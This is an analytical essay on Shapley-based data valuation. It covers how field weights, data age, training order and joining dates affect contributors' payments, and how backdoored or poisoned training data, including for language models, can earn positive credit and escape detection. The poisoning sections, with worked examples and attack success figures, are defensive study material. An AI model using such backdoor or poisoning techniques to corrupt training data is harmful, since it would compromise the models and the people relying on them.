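The simplest remedy is for contributors to agree on the weights before the company calculates any values. Once P's owner and Q's owner know their scores, each has a reason to argue for more weight on the subject where their data scores higher. A fair balance may be easier to agree on beforehand, although a physics supplier can probably still guess which weight will pay best.

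The company could also base the weights on money. If it earns 40% of its revenue from physics customers and the rest from chemistry customers, and revenue in each field rises in proportion to the test score, then $w = 0.4$, so P gets 18 and Q gets 12. Diehl and Wilson see promise in this approach because it is closer to the original idea of utility in game theory, the reward a coalition could obtain by itself. But estimating costs and revenue involves further choices. Revenue is also a poor measure of scientific importance, and it may leave out harms to people who are not customers.

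Publishing the specification would at least let contributors see what the company chose. Naggita and LaChance propose documents called DValCards, which have six sections: an introduction, a flowchart of the system, the data, the valuation method, the results, and ethical issues and recommendations. The method section names the valuation rule, learning algorithm, performance metric and evaluation data.

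Their example card describes a valuation of 1,600 handwritten digits and a decision to keep the highest-valued 80%. It notes that the digits 3, 4, 5 and 6 were over-represented among the discarded examples and that this selection reduced accuracy, and it recommends considering other valuation methods. A contributor could learn much more from such a card than from a list of scores. Naggita and LaChance still argue against using leave-one-out or Shapley-based scores directly as prices, and they acknowledge that getting people to adopt the cards may be hard.

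Diehl and Wilson doubt that transparency is enough if the valuator can still choose any utility function. They suggest keeping records of how the valuator built the function, reaching consensus on it, or setting standards for each field. A published specification restrains a biased valuator most if it appears before the values. If it appears afterwards, it may only document the function the valuator chose after trying several and comparing the results.

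### Reporting a range

The company could also report a range of values, as a market can when the joining order is uncertain. If the suppliers agree only that $w$ should be between 0.4 and 0.6, P's value is between 18 and 22 and Q's is between 8 and 12. The company can pay P 18 and Q 8 immediately and keep the remaining 4 until they agree. P is worth more than Q at every weight in the range, so they can settle the ranking without an exact weight.

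If they agree only on a range from 0.2 to 0.5, P's value is between 14 and 20 and Q's is between 10 and 16. The ranking flips within this range, so the company cannot say which dataset is worth more. It would also have to hold back 6 of the 30 points.

These calculations need no extra training because the extreme values occur at the ends of the range of weights. Other choices, such as a new validation set, require new scores, and a new algorithm requires retraining the models. Diehl and Wilson praise Tang and colleagues for repeating their valuation of chest X-rays with other models and test sets, but say researchers often skip this step because even one valuation takes a lot of computation.

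A range also covers only the utility functions someone thought to include. A valuator could make the results look certain by leaving out an awkward metric, or make them useless by including implausible ones. So the contributors would still need to agree on which utility functions are acceptable, though this should be easier than agreeing on a single one.

### What would settle the question

Shapley valuation can allow for differences between fields, despite the charge that it cannot. The physics and chemistry example shows that it can value each field separately and combine the results. The charge is stronger when applied to payment, because turning those separate values into a single payment requires a weight that the formula cannot supply. Zahn and colleagues' method does not supply it either.

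An experiment could test how much this matters in practice. Before a real data market calculated any values, its contributors and buyers would list every algorithm, metric, validation set and treatment of small coalitions that they considered acceptable. An independent valuator would then calculate each contributor's payment under every combination, repeating some calculations to measure sampling error. If the payments hardly varied beyond that error, the choice of utility function would be a minor matter of convention. Such agreement would be enough for dividing payment but not for choosing data, because different utilities can produce identical Shapley values.

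If the payments varied widely with the choice of utility function, the Shapley value could not justify any one of them without a further agreement about what the model is for. Existing experiments suggest that payments could vary widely or only a little, but most of them value individual records in small tables of data. Tests with a few large suppliers to a language model would be more informative about commercial data deals. They still would not settle how much weight to give physics relative to chemistry, because that depends on what the contributors and buyers want from the model.

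## Whether the time at which data was made should change its value

Choosing a validation set also means choosing the period in which a model should do well. A model that forecasts next month's traffic needs recent journeys, while one that proves theorems can learn from proofs of any age. Zahn and colleagues object that Shapley-based methods ignore time, but time can mean four different things, which affect Data Shapley in different ways:

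| Meaning of time | Effect on Data Shapley |
|---|---|
| Age: when someone made the data | Indirect, through the scores |
| Place in training: when the model learns from the data | None, if each coalition's data goes into one pool |
| Joining date: when the contributor supplied the data | None |
| Growth: how much other data arrives later | Values change at the next calculation |

The objection is therefore correct for joining dates and, under the usual utility function, for place in training, but only partly correct for age.

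### Age and current test data

Drift is change over time in a model's inputs or in the correct answers to them. It can make old data misleading, and a validation set from the current period will reveal this. Suppose one supplier recorded journey times in a city in 2016 and another in 2026, after the city built a ring road. A company trains a model on both sets of records and could test it on journeys from either year.

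| | Tested on 2016 journeys | Tested on 2026 journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Score, old records alone | 30 | 10 |
| Score, new records alone | 20 | 30 |
| Score, both | 40 | 30 |
| Shapley value, old records | 25 | 5 |
| Shapley value, new records | 15 | 25 |

The calculation uses no dates, but the old records are worth less on the 2026 test because they do less to improve predictions of current journeys. If the company also halved their value for age, it would penalise the supplier twice for the data being out of date.

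This remedy fails if the company mixes records from all years and picks the validation set at random, because old records are then credited for predicting old journeys. Using only the latest records for validation solves this. Data is harder to value for a model that will stay in use for years, since nobody has test data from the future. A discount could then reflect how quickly the data is likely to go out of date, but that depends on what the data describes as well as its age. Records of where the streets are should stay accurate for longer than records of how busy they are.

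### Temporal-Decay Shapley

Pang, Mi and Chen (2026), in *Temporal-Decay Shapley*, put an age discount into the Shapley formula itself. Let $\Delta t_i$ be the time between example $i$ and a reference date, usually that of the newest training example. They multiply each of the example's marginal contributions by $e^{-\lambda\Delta t_i}$, where $\lambda$ sets how fast value decays. This weight depends on the example's date but is the same for every coalition, so it can move outside the sum:

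$$\phi_i^{\text{TDS}} = e^{-\lambda\Delta t_i}\,\phi_i.$$

The result is the ordinary Shapley value multiplied by a discount, so anyone with the Shapley values and dates could calculate it without training another model.

The discount breaks two of the four Shapley axioms, although Pang and colleagues write that their method preserves the fairness of the Shapley value. Symmetry fails because two examples that contribute equally to every coalition get different values if their dates differ. Efficiency fails because the discounted values need not add up to the model's score. Suppose two examples have values of +6 and −2, and the model's score is 4. If age halves the second value to −1, the total becomes 5. The discount also reduces the penalty for harmful data as the data gets older, just as multiplying by a trust weight reduces the penalty for distrusted contributors.

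Two variants change the discount. One replaces $\Delta t_i$ with $\Delta t_i^p$. If $p$ is greater than 1, decay speeds up with age, which suits data that stays useful for a while and then expires. The other, Multi-Scale Temporal-Decay Shapley, calculates each example's value at several decay rates, adds the results and divides the sum by their variance plus a small constant, $\varepsilon$. Pang and colleagues intend this to favour examples whose value is similar at every rate.

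However, the variance grows with the square of the ordinary value, so the division can reverse a ranking. Suppose two examples of the same age have discounts of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at the three rates, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If their ordinary values are 1 and 3, their multi-scale values are about 49 and 22, so whoever contributed the more useful example could earn less.

### Noise detection and removal

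Pang and colleagues tested these methods on 1,500 examples from each of four datasets. For noise detection, they flipped some labels at random and used the AUC to measure how well low values identified those examples. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for guessing. For the removal test, they deleted the highest-valued examples first and measured the fall in accuracy, giving early losses the most weight. A larger fall suggests a method is better at finding important examples. The table compares an ordinary Shapley estimate with the basic Temporal-Decay version (TDS), using logistic regression.

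| Dataset | Time span | Noise AUC, Shapley | Noise AUC, TDS | Accuracy fall, Shapley | Accuracy fall, TDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 0.01 days | 0.711 | 0.721 | 0.235 | 0.328 |
| Wind | 0.01 days | 0.714 | 0.705 | 0.304 | 0.412 |
| Electricity | 0.01 days | 0.806 | 0.753 | 0.228 | 0.430 |
| Traffic | 62.46 days | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.246 | 0.384 |

Pang and colleagues also used a naive Bayes model, which makes eight combinations of dataset and model. In the noise test, a time-aware method did best in three of them, and the ordinary Shapley estimate was best or joint best in the other five. This is unsurprising, because random label errors don't depend on the data's age. In the removal test, the multi-scale version was best or joint best for every dataset, model and measure of damage.

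The removal results still provide little evidence about the effect of age. In three of the four datasets, all the timestamps fall within about 14 minutes, which is too short to contain the daily and weekly patterns that Pang and colleagues describe in the electricity data. Unless the decay rate was very high, the discount would hardly have changed the ranking of examples in those datasets. Some of the improvement may come from differences in how the methods estimate values. For example, the Temporal-Decay Shapley algorithm gives no credit to the first example in each joining order.

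The traffic dataset, which spans two months, is the only one that could show a real effect of age. The basic discount increased the drop in accuracy from 0.246 to 0.384 with logistic regression, but only from 0.113 to 0.121 with naive Bayes.

### ANML's age factor

Zahn and colleagues tested whether their age factor improves training when data goes out of date. They divided the Wine dataset into five artificial periods and made older labels more likely to be wrong. They also corrupted 30% of the data, as in their other experiments. The table shows the test error of the softmax blend, which averages their gradient and credential scores.

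| Label drift | Without age factor | With age factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| 0.3 | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.4 | 19.8% | 20.2% |

The age factor lowered the blend's error at a drift level of 0.3 and raised it slightly at the other four levels. At 0.3, it also lowered the two-stage gate's error from 15.0% to 13.3%. Zahn and colleagues suggest that the highest level had too much bad data for any method to handle. That does not explain the results at 0.1 and 0.2, so the gain at 0.3 may be partly due to chance.

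They also tried shifting the measurements of older samples while leaving their labels correct. In this test, the age factor increased the error at every level, by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. The model could still learn the right classes from the old samples, so giving them less weight wasted useful data. Even when labels go out of date, age only roughly indicates which ones. At a drift level of 0.3, most of the oldest labels are still valid, but the factor reduces the weight of all of them equally.

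### Identical data at different checkpoints

Two datasets of the same age can enter training at different times. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, one supplier's data improves a model by 5 points. The developer saves this version, called a checkpoint, and continues training it on identical data from another supplier. The second supplier's data adds only 1 point because the model has already learned most of what it contains.

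Asymmetric Data Shapley, which counts earlier groups of contributions before later ones, gives the earlier supplier 5 and the later supplier 1. The ordinary Shapley value also depends on how much the later dataset would have added to the original model. Zheng and colleagues suppose it would have added 5, so each supplier gets 3. Leave-one-out gives each supplier 1, because removing either dataset would lower the final score from 6 to 5.

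| Rule | Data used first | Data used second |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Data Shapley | 5 | 1 |
| Ordinary Shapley value | 3 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 |

The equal split depends on the assumed score. If the later stage of training makes smaller changes to the model, the second dataset might have added only 3 points to the original model. The ordinary Shapley values would then be 4 and 2.

Asymmetric Data Shapley accurately describes how the score rose, but that may not be a fair basis for payment. Both suppliers provided the same data, and the developer decided whose to use first. If the developer had tossed a coin, each supplier would have received 3 points on average, the same as under the ordinary Shapley value. But a developer who chooses the order can favour one supplier.

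### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal, Song and Jia, 2025) extends this kind of accounting to individual training steps. Neural networks usually learn from a small batch of examples at a time. In-Run Data Shapley treats each step as a separate game whose players are the examples in that batch. A coalition's score is how much the validation loss, a measure of the model's error, would fall if only its examples updated the model at that step.

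By linearity, an example's total value is the sum of its values over all the steps that used it. If a document lowers the loss by 0.004 at one step and raises it by 0.001 at another, its value is 0.003. The values of all the examples add up to the total fall in loss during the run.

Because each step changes the model only slightly, a simple approximation works well:

$$\phi_z \approx \sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z_{\text{val}})\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z).$$

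Here $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the step size, $w_t$ is the current model and $\ell$ is the loss. The product of the two gradients is positive when learning from training example $z$ also reduces the error on validation example $z_{\text{val}}$. This approximation adds almost no training time and doesn't require retraining the model on other coalitions. A more precise version also accounts for how the examples in a batch affect one another.

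The researchers used the precise version to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the Pile, a large text collection. They measured how much each kind of text helped with mathematics. Scientific preprints, many of them mathematical, received far more credit than their share of the collection. General web pages had positive values in the first few training steps, then negative values that eventually approached zero. The researchers think general text teaches basic grammar and common knowledge, which the model needs most at the beginning. The same text can therefore have different values depending on when a developer uses it, even if its content stays up to date.

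### Ripple Shapley

In-Run Data Shapley takes the model at each step as given, although earlier data helped to produce it. In *Ripple Shapley*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues object that early updates shape what the model learns later, so step-by-step credit misses part of their effect. They study federated learning, in which organisations called clients train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server.

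Their method adds two terms. The drop term measures the immediate effect of a client's data, much as In-Run Data Shapley does. The ripple term follows that effect through later rounds of training, multiplying it in each round by

$$I-\eta H,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves around the current model, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an update unchanged. Where the loss is flat, an early change to the model survives in full. Where it curves, later training can undo the change. If each round multiplies the change by 0.8, only about 11% remains after ten rounds.

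Zeng and colleagues describe two clients with identical data, one joining early and the other only in the final rounds. The clients get different values because the early data has more time to influence the model. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, most ripple terms hardly changed after 20 rounds. A full run of 100 rounds with valuation took about twice as long as training without it.

The ripple term also favours early clients because it sums an update's effect on the loss after each of several later rounds, so it counts a lasting effect repeatedly. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 1 and the improvement persists unchanged. If the term follows the update for 20 rounds, the update can get a value of about 20, while the same improvement in the final round gets 1, even though the finished model benefits equally from both. Zeng and colleagues plan to pay clients in proportion to their values,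 which keeps payments within the budget but doesn't remove this advantage.

The main experiments used the values to decide how much influence each client had on the shared model. This often improved accuracy when some clients had poor data, with an average gain of more than 10% when the data included images from unfamiliar classes. The experiments show that the values can help manage clients, but do not test whether early clients deserve 20 times as much.

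### How much early data affects the finished model

A more direct measure is how much worse the finished model would be if one training step had left out a particular example. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates this by following the example's effect through every later step, using the same kind of multiplication as Ripple Shapley. This measure includes only the effect on the final loss, so a lasting improvement counts once.

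They applied the method to a language model with 410 million parameters and found that data had a large influence in a very short first phase of training, much less during a long middle phase, and gradually more again in the last phase. Choosing better data only in the first and last phases, which made up less than half of training, improved the model about as much as choosing it throughout. Choosing it only in the first phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half of the improvement.

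Early and late data both matter a lot in this case. Wang and colleagues also show why an early example can lose influence. If many later examples cover the same topic, such as quantum computing, the model would have learned the material anyway. The early example remains important if the topic is rare in later data.

*SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to Ripple Shapley and discounts contributions from earlier rounds. It is meant to forecast passenger surges on high-speed railways, where recent conditions matter most. Suppose the weight doubles each round, so that three rounds have weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. A client that adds 7 points is credited with 1 if it adds them in the first round and 4 if it adds them in the last.

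Giving more weight to later training rounds assumes that they contain more recent data. But a station could submit old passenger records in the final round and get full weight for them, while another could lose credit for records that were new when it submitted them in an early round. If the concern is that passenger behaviour has changed, testing on recent journeys addresses it more directly.

### Rewards for joining early

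Contributors might deserve more for joining early even if the date has no effect on the model. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) considers hospitals that join a shared project at different times because of legal delays or data preparation. The first to join risk getting a late reward or none, and their participation may persuade others to follow. The paper limits this argument to data that keeps its value, such as medical records, and excludes data such as stock prices, where recent observations predict better.

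The simplest approach is to divide each Shapley value by a number that rises with the joining date, but this can leave a latecomer with less than it would get alone. Suppose two hospitals' datasets score 0.2 each alone and 1 together, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If one joins four periods late and the project divides its value by five, it gets 0.1, half of what it would get alone. The division also penalises a latecomer whose data is essential. If neither dataset were any use without the other, the late hospital would still get only a fifth as much as the early one.

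Chen and colleagues propose two schemes that avoid both problems. The first calculates Shapley values for each period using only the contributors who have joined by then, gives everyone else the score of their own data alone, and rewards each contributor with a weighted average over the periods. The second keeps the score of each contributor's own data unchanged but discounts the extra benefit of combining data, according to when the last member of each combination joined.

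Suppose P, Q and R each score 10 alone and each pair among them adds 6, so all three together score 48. P and Q join in the first period and R joins in the second. P and Q get 13 each for the first period while R gets 10, and all three get 16 for the second. If both periods have equal weight, the final rewards are 14.5 each for P and Q and 13 for R. The other scheme gives the same rewards if it halves the 6 added by each pair that includes R. The table compares these rewards with the ordinary Shapley values and with Asymmetric Data Shapley applied in order of joining.

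| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Either time-aware scheme | 14.5 | 14.5 | 13 |
| Asymmetric Data Shapley | 13 | 13 | 22 |

If contributions were counted in order of joining, the latecomer, R, would get the most, because R's data would complement data already there. A rule based on joining order that protects original data from copies can therefore discourage people from joining early.

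R's delay also lowers the rewards for P and Q under the time-aware schemes, and the rewards add up to 42 instead of 48. Chen and colleagues can accept this because they reward contributors with trained models of different quality, which cost little to copy. A market dividing a fixed 48 could scale the rewards up, giving P and Q about 16.6 each and R about 14.9.

The guarantees require combined data to be worth at least as much as the sum of its parts, which is not true of copies. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a group's worth as how much the full score would fall without it. This leaves the Shapley values the same but weakens the guarantee that everyone gets at least the worth of their own data. For example, a dataset that someone else has copied is worth zero on its own under this definition.

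In one experiment, a contributor with slightly more valuable data than another got a smaller reward after joining three or more periods late. When the gap in data value was large, joining early did not make up for it. These results follow from the formulas and from how strongly the organiser chooses to adjust for time. Testing whether the rewards make hospitals join sooner would require offering them to real hospitals.

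### What happens as more contributors arrive

A contributor's value can fall over time even if the data stays accurate and nobody discounts it for age. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) keep one owner's dataset fixed and study its Shapley value as other owners join. They assume that the newcomers' datasets are independent draws from one population and that small changes in the mix of data have small effects on the utility.

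Adding a fixed dataset to a coalition of $k$ other owners changes the mix by roughly $1/k$. The Shapley value averages these effects over coalitions of every size. With $I$ owners in total, it is approximately

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{n_i c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{I-1}}{I},$$

where $n_i$ is the size of the owner's dataset and $\bar n$ is the average size. The number $c_i$ measures how far the dataset differs from the general population in ways that improve or worsen the model. For large $I$, the value shrinks in proportion to $\log I / I$.

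The second fraction is about 0.28 with 10 owners, 0.052 with 100 and 0.0075 with 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 owners therefore cuts the value to a little under a fifth of what it was. The value falls more slowly than an equal share would because small coalitions still contribute to it. With 1,000 owners, about half of the approximate value comes from coalitions of 23 or fewer others.

The formula also implies that a dataset resembling the average loses value faster as the market gets more crowded. Its $c_i$ is near zero, so its value shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/I$. Unusual data keeps more of its value if it helps the model, but its value can be negative if it harms the model.

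Tamine and colleagues assume that the population stays the same as more data arrives. If later contributors instead bring a different kind of data, an early dataset might become rarer and more valuable. Payment also depends on how the market uses the values. An owner paid once on joining keeps that money, but one who receives a share of each year's revenue gets a smaller share as others join, though possibly of a larger total.

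### Stale data and foundational work

A discount based only on age reduces the value of a 20-year-old theorem as much as that of a 20-year-old price list. Zahn and colleagues partly address this by using different decay rates for different fields. They also suggest mixing the rates when one field uses a result from another, but they have not tested this. For a 20-year-old mathematical result used in machine learning, the age factor would be 0.98 at the mathematics rate and 0.14 at the machine learning rate. An equal mix would give 0.56, so the result would keep more of its credit than at the machine learning rate alone.

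Experiments can show whether age should lower the value of data. A developer could value data with and without a discount for age, train a model on each list's highest-valued examples, and test both models on cases collected months later. If the discounted list repeatedly produced better models, the discount would have accounted for something the current test missed. The developer could also use the results to estimate the decay rate for each kind of data. Pang and colleagues' removal test comes closest to this experiment, but its mostly 14-minute timestamps cannot show how value changes over months or years.

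The argument for valuing foundational work more highly is that other people built on it. An original result may have a low marginal contribution today because textbooks and later papers repeat it. A rule that counts originals before copies can restore the credit lost to this copying without using the result's age. But work that became useful only later, like the unlabelled data in the earlier example, would get nothing under that rule. The ordinary Shapley value would give it a share, provided the work is one of the players.

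A market can also reward past usefulness by valuing data separately in each period. In the ring-road example, the old records were the only ones available in 2016, so they would earn all 30 points for that year. In 2026 they would earn 5 and the new records 25. If both years count equally, the totals are 35 points for the old records and 25 for the new ones. The supplier of the old records gets credit for the years in which they were useful and earns less as they go out of date, without anyone having to set a fixed rate of decay. But a theorem that nobody used for twenty years would earn nothing for that time, and its later credit would depend on records linking it to the work that finally used it.

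## When poisoned data earns positive credit

Poisoned data can harm a model from the start, whereas old data may have been accurate when it was supplied. Zahn and colleagues object that Shapley-based methods give a poisoned sample positive value if it reduces training loss, the model's error on its own training data. As worded, the objection applies only if the utility is training loss or the validation set contains poisoned examples, because standard Data Shapley measures performance on held-out examples. But some poisoned data also earns positive credit on clean held-out examples, mainly because accuracy does not measure the harm the data does.

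### Training loss

Suppose a training set has 900 honest images and 100 from an attacker, who added a small mark to each one and gave it a wrong label. A model trained only on the honest images matches all 900 honest labels but none of the attacker's, so its accuracy on the whole training set is 90%. Adding the attacker's images trains the model to give marked images the attacker's labels, which raises this accuracy to 100%. The attacker earns credit for the increase because the attacker's own labels are counted as correct, and would earn no such credit if accuracy were measured on an honest validation set.

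*Secure-CHG* (2026) treats high training loss as a warning sign instead. It reports that malicious clients in federated learning have trouble fitting their poisoned samples, so their training loss stays higher than that of honest clients. It builds this loss into a Shapley-type score. The approach makes sense for random wrong labels, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. But a backdoor is a pattern, and a backdoored model has low error on both the corrupted training set and clean new data, according to *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025).

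### A label-flipper and a backdoor supplier

Suppose an honest contributor, A, has data that scores 40 on clean validation examples. A second contributor supplies data with wrong labels. This data scores −10 alone, which is worse than no data, and lowers the score from 40 to 30 when added to A's. It subtracts 10 whether it joins first or second, so its Shapley value is −10.

Now suppose A's partner is B, who supplies mostly useful data with a hidden backdoor. B's data scores 20 alone and raises A's score from 40 to 42. B's Shapley value is the average of 20 and 2, so B earns 11 of the 42 points. The validation examples do not contain the trigger, so the backdoor does not lower the score.

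The company could add a security test to the utility function. Suppose that whenever B's data is present, the backdoor works on 90% of inputs that contain the trigger, and the company subtracts 0.2 times this success rate from the score. Every coalition that includes B then loses 18 points.

| Case | A alone | Other alone | Both | A's value | Other's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-flipper, clean accuracy | 40 | −10 | 30 | 40 | −10 |
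| Backdoor supplier, clean accuracy | 40 | 20 | 42 | 31 | 11 |
| Backdoor supplier, with penalty | 40 | 2 | 24 | 31 | −7 |

B's value falls to −7 and A's stays the same, because the penalty applies only when B is present. Any penalty weight above 11/90, or about 0.12, makes B's value negative. But the correction works only if someone can already measure the backdoor. If the company tests for the wrong trigger, it will measure a success rate near zero and B will keep the 11 points.

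### When clean data activates the backdoor

How well a backdoor works may depend on the coalition. In several settings, including language models and an image classifier, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to create a backdoor on its own but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone don't establish whether the bad behaviour goes with the trigger or with some other feature they share. The clean examples show that it goes with the trigger.

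A and B share the penalty if B's backdoor works only when A's data is present. B alone then scores 20, and the two together score 24. B's value is the average of 20 and −16, which is 2, and A's value falls from 31 to 22. The backdoor needs both datasets, so the Shapley value divides the 18-point penalty equally between them. A loses 9 points because of B's attack, and B still earns positive credit.

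Asymmetric Data Shapley would assign the whole penalty to whoever's data came second. If A's data came first, A would get 40 and B would get −16. If B's data came first, A would get 4 and B would get 20. A rule based on joining order therefore protects A only if A can prove that its data came first.

### Positive values in a nearest-neighbour model

The exact formula for nearest-neighbour classifiers shows another way for poison to earn credit on clean data. Take one validation example and sort the $N$ training examples by their similarity to it. The utility is the share of the $K$ votes that go to the right label. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, give the value of the least similar training example as

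$$\phi = \begin{cases}1/N & \text{if its label matches the validation example's label,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This value is never negative, because the least similar example votes only in coalitions with fewer than $K$ other members, where it fills an empty place instead of displacing a more similar one. The same values apply to a group of the least similar examples if they all have the same label.

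Suppose that 2,500 of 50,000 training images contain a trigger and have the label "airplane", and that the trigger makes them less similar to every clean validation image than the clean training images are. If a tenth of the validation images show airplanes, each poisoned image has a value of 0.1/50,000, averaged over the validation images. The values of all the poisoned images add up to 0.005, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1. If the full dataset scores 0.9, the average clean training image has about nine times the value of a poisoned one. Ranking by value could therefore help to find the poisoned images, even though they all have positive values.

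Poisoned images that lie close to clean images of another class earn less credit, because they displace neighbours with the right label. The poisoner's small positive value in Lee and colleagues' MNIST experiment also came partly from small coalitions. Giving these coalitions less weight, as the Banzhaf value does, would reduce this kind of credit but would not reveal a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged.

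### How attacks affect clean accuracy

Random wrong labels usually lower clean accuracy, so they tend to get low or negative values. Backdoors can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested them on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The success rate was at least 96.7% in every test, and clean accuracy on MNIST changed by at most 1.15 percentage points.

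Some attackers can also create a backdoor by changing only labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied FLIP, an attack that carefully chooses which labels to change. The table compares FLIP with two results from the other study.

| Attack | Share of data poisoned | Change in clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in MNIST images, logistic regression | 5% | +0.05 points | 98.6% |
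| Trigger in Fashion-MNIST images, linear classifier | 20% | −3.3 points | Over 99% |
| Chosen label changes in CIFAR10 | 3% | −3.1 points | 99.7% |

These studies did not calculate Shapley values, which also depend on smaller coalitions. But their figures show how little a measure based on clean accuracy might penalise a backdoor. In the FLIP attack, clean accuracy fell by an average of about 0.002 points for each of the 1,500 changed labels. A supplier who also provided thousands of honest examples could easily earn enough credit to outweigh that loss.

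Other attackers slightly alter examples and leave their labels correct. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes such attacks that make a model misclassify a single chosen case. If a validation set of 10,000 examples included that case, the error would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points; otherwise, it would not affect accuracy at all. The altered examples otherwise look like normal members of their class, so they may earn normal credit.

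Human inspection is unlikely to solve this problem. In an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned examples that had altered features but correct labels.

### Poison in the validation set

A contaminated validation set can reward an attacker directly. Suppose that a tenth of the validation examples contain B's trigger and the label B wants. A's data gets none of these right, while any coalition with B's data gets 90% of them right. Without a security penalty, B's value rises from 11 to

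$$0.9\times 11 + 0.1\times 90 = 18.9,$$

and A's falls from 31 to 27.9. Contamination can also change the sign of a value. If B's data were worth −5 on clean examples, it would have a positive value once just over 5% of the validation set contained the trigger.

Random labelling errors do much less damage. In a task with two possible labels, if a share $e$ of the validation labels is wrong at random, every expected difference in accuracy is multiplied by $1-2e$. With 10% errors, the label-flipper's value would move from −10 to −8. The sign would change only if more than half of the labels were wrong.

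Wu and colleagues illustrated the same dependence with MNIST images altered to fool a model. They put some of these images in a training set of 1,000 and used a validation set of 100 images, all of them altered. They reasoned that the altered training images should be more valuable than the normal ones because they help the model classify other altered images. That result is right for a company that wants its model to resist such alterations, but an attacker who controls the validation set can also exploit this dependence.

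Some federated learning methods avoid a validation set by comparing each client with the shared model. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that this model may already include malicious updates, which makes it an unreliable standard.

### Detection experiments

There is much less evidence about the Shapley values of backdoored data than about those of data with ordinary wrong labels. Tian and colleagues note that earlier work had shown the benefits of Data Shapley only on limited datasets and in limited settings, such as data with added noise. The most detailed backdoor experiments date from 2019 and 2023. They mostly use KNN-Shapley, the nearest-neighbour shortcut, and measure how early poisoned data appears in a ranking, not whether its values are positive.

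Wu and colleagues tested watermarks, which data owners add to training examples to prove later that a model used them. One kind works like a backdoor. The owner adds a pattern, such as the word "TEST", to some images and gives them all the same label. In three tests, watermarked images made up 10% of the data. KNN-Shapley generally found them sooner than the other methods, although a truncated Monte Carlo estimate of the Shapley value did about as well on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images. Neither that estimate nor leave-one-out finished within three hours in the other two tests, which used 10,000 digits and 1,000 faces.

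The other kind of watermark uses unusual images, such as abstract pictures, with labels assigned by the owner. Average KNN-Shapley values did not clearly separate these from normal images, because both tended to have low values for some validation examples. Wu and colleagues instead ranked each training image by its highest value for any single validation example, since a normal image usually helps with at least one example and an abstract picture does not. This worked better than the other methods on images of digits, objects and house numbers. It would probably work less well on poisoned images that still help the model recognise their class.

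Just and Kang compared LAVA, their distance-based method, with KNN-Shapley and other methods on larger datasets. All the methods had 10,000 clean validation examples.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | LAVA | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square trigger, CIFAR10 | 2,500 (5%) | At least 80% of the poison in the lowest 10,000 | Attack weakened only after more than 13,000 removals |
| Blended picture, traffic signs | 1,764 (5%) | All the poison in the lowest 5,000 | KNN-Shapley, the next best, needed about 11,000 |
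| Correctly labelled frogs blended with a cat, CIFAR10 | 50 (0.1%) | 80% of the poison in the lowest 11,000 | The next best method needed well over twice as many |

On the traffic signs, KNN-Shapley did better than chance, but a developer using it would have had to discard nearly a third of the data to remove all the poisoned data. For the correctly labelled frogs, even LAVA had to flag more than a fifth of the dataset to find 40 of the 50 poisoned images.

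Just and Kang left out sampling-based Shapley estimates because they were infeasible on datasets of this size. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (2024) also concludes that KNN-Shapley was the only feasible method for its experiments. This helps explain the lack of evidence, since a nearest-neighbour model may respond to a trigger differently from the neural network a company plans to use.

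More recent work often scores whole clients in federated learning. *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) uses Shapley values to identify malicious clients, measuring how much each client adds to average accuracy in different groups. Comparing many groups can make a harmful client easier to recognise. But a backdoor can leave average accuracy intact, so a client that plants one won't reliably get a low score.

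### Adding security tests to the utility

Companies can extend the utility function beyond accuracy. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) measures clients' contributions to other objectives separately and describes earlier work that gives more influence to clients who make the model more robust. It also warns that attackers can use poisoned data to manipulate contribution scores.

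A security test needs a baseline because models make some of these errors without any attack. In Dey and Islam's experiments, a model trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats and 0.1% of trucks with the trigger as deer. The company should subtract this baseline from the attack's success rate so that it doesn't penalise honest contributors for ordinary mistakes.

A contributor can also offset the penalty by supplying more useful data. If B's value on clean accuracy rose to 30, B would still earn 12 after losing 18 for the backdoor. A company that considers a backdoor unacceptable should reject the data, however much the rest of it helps.

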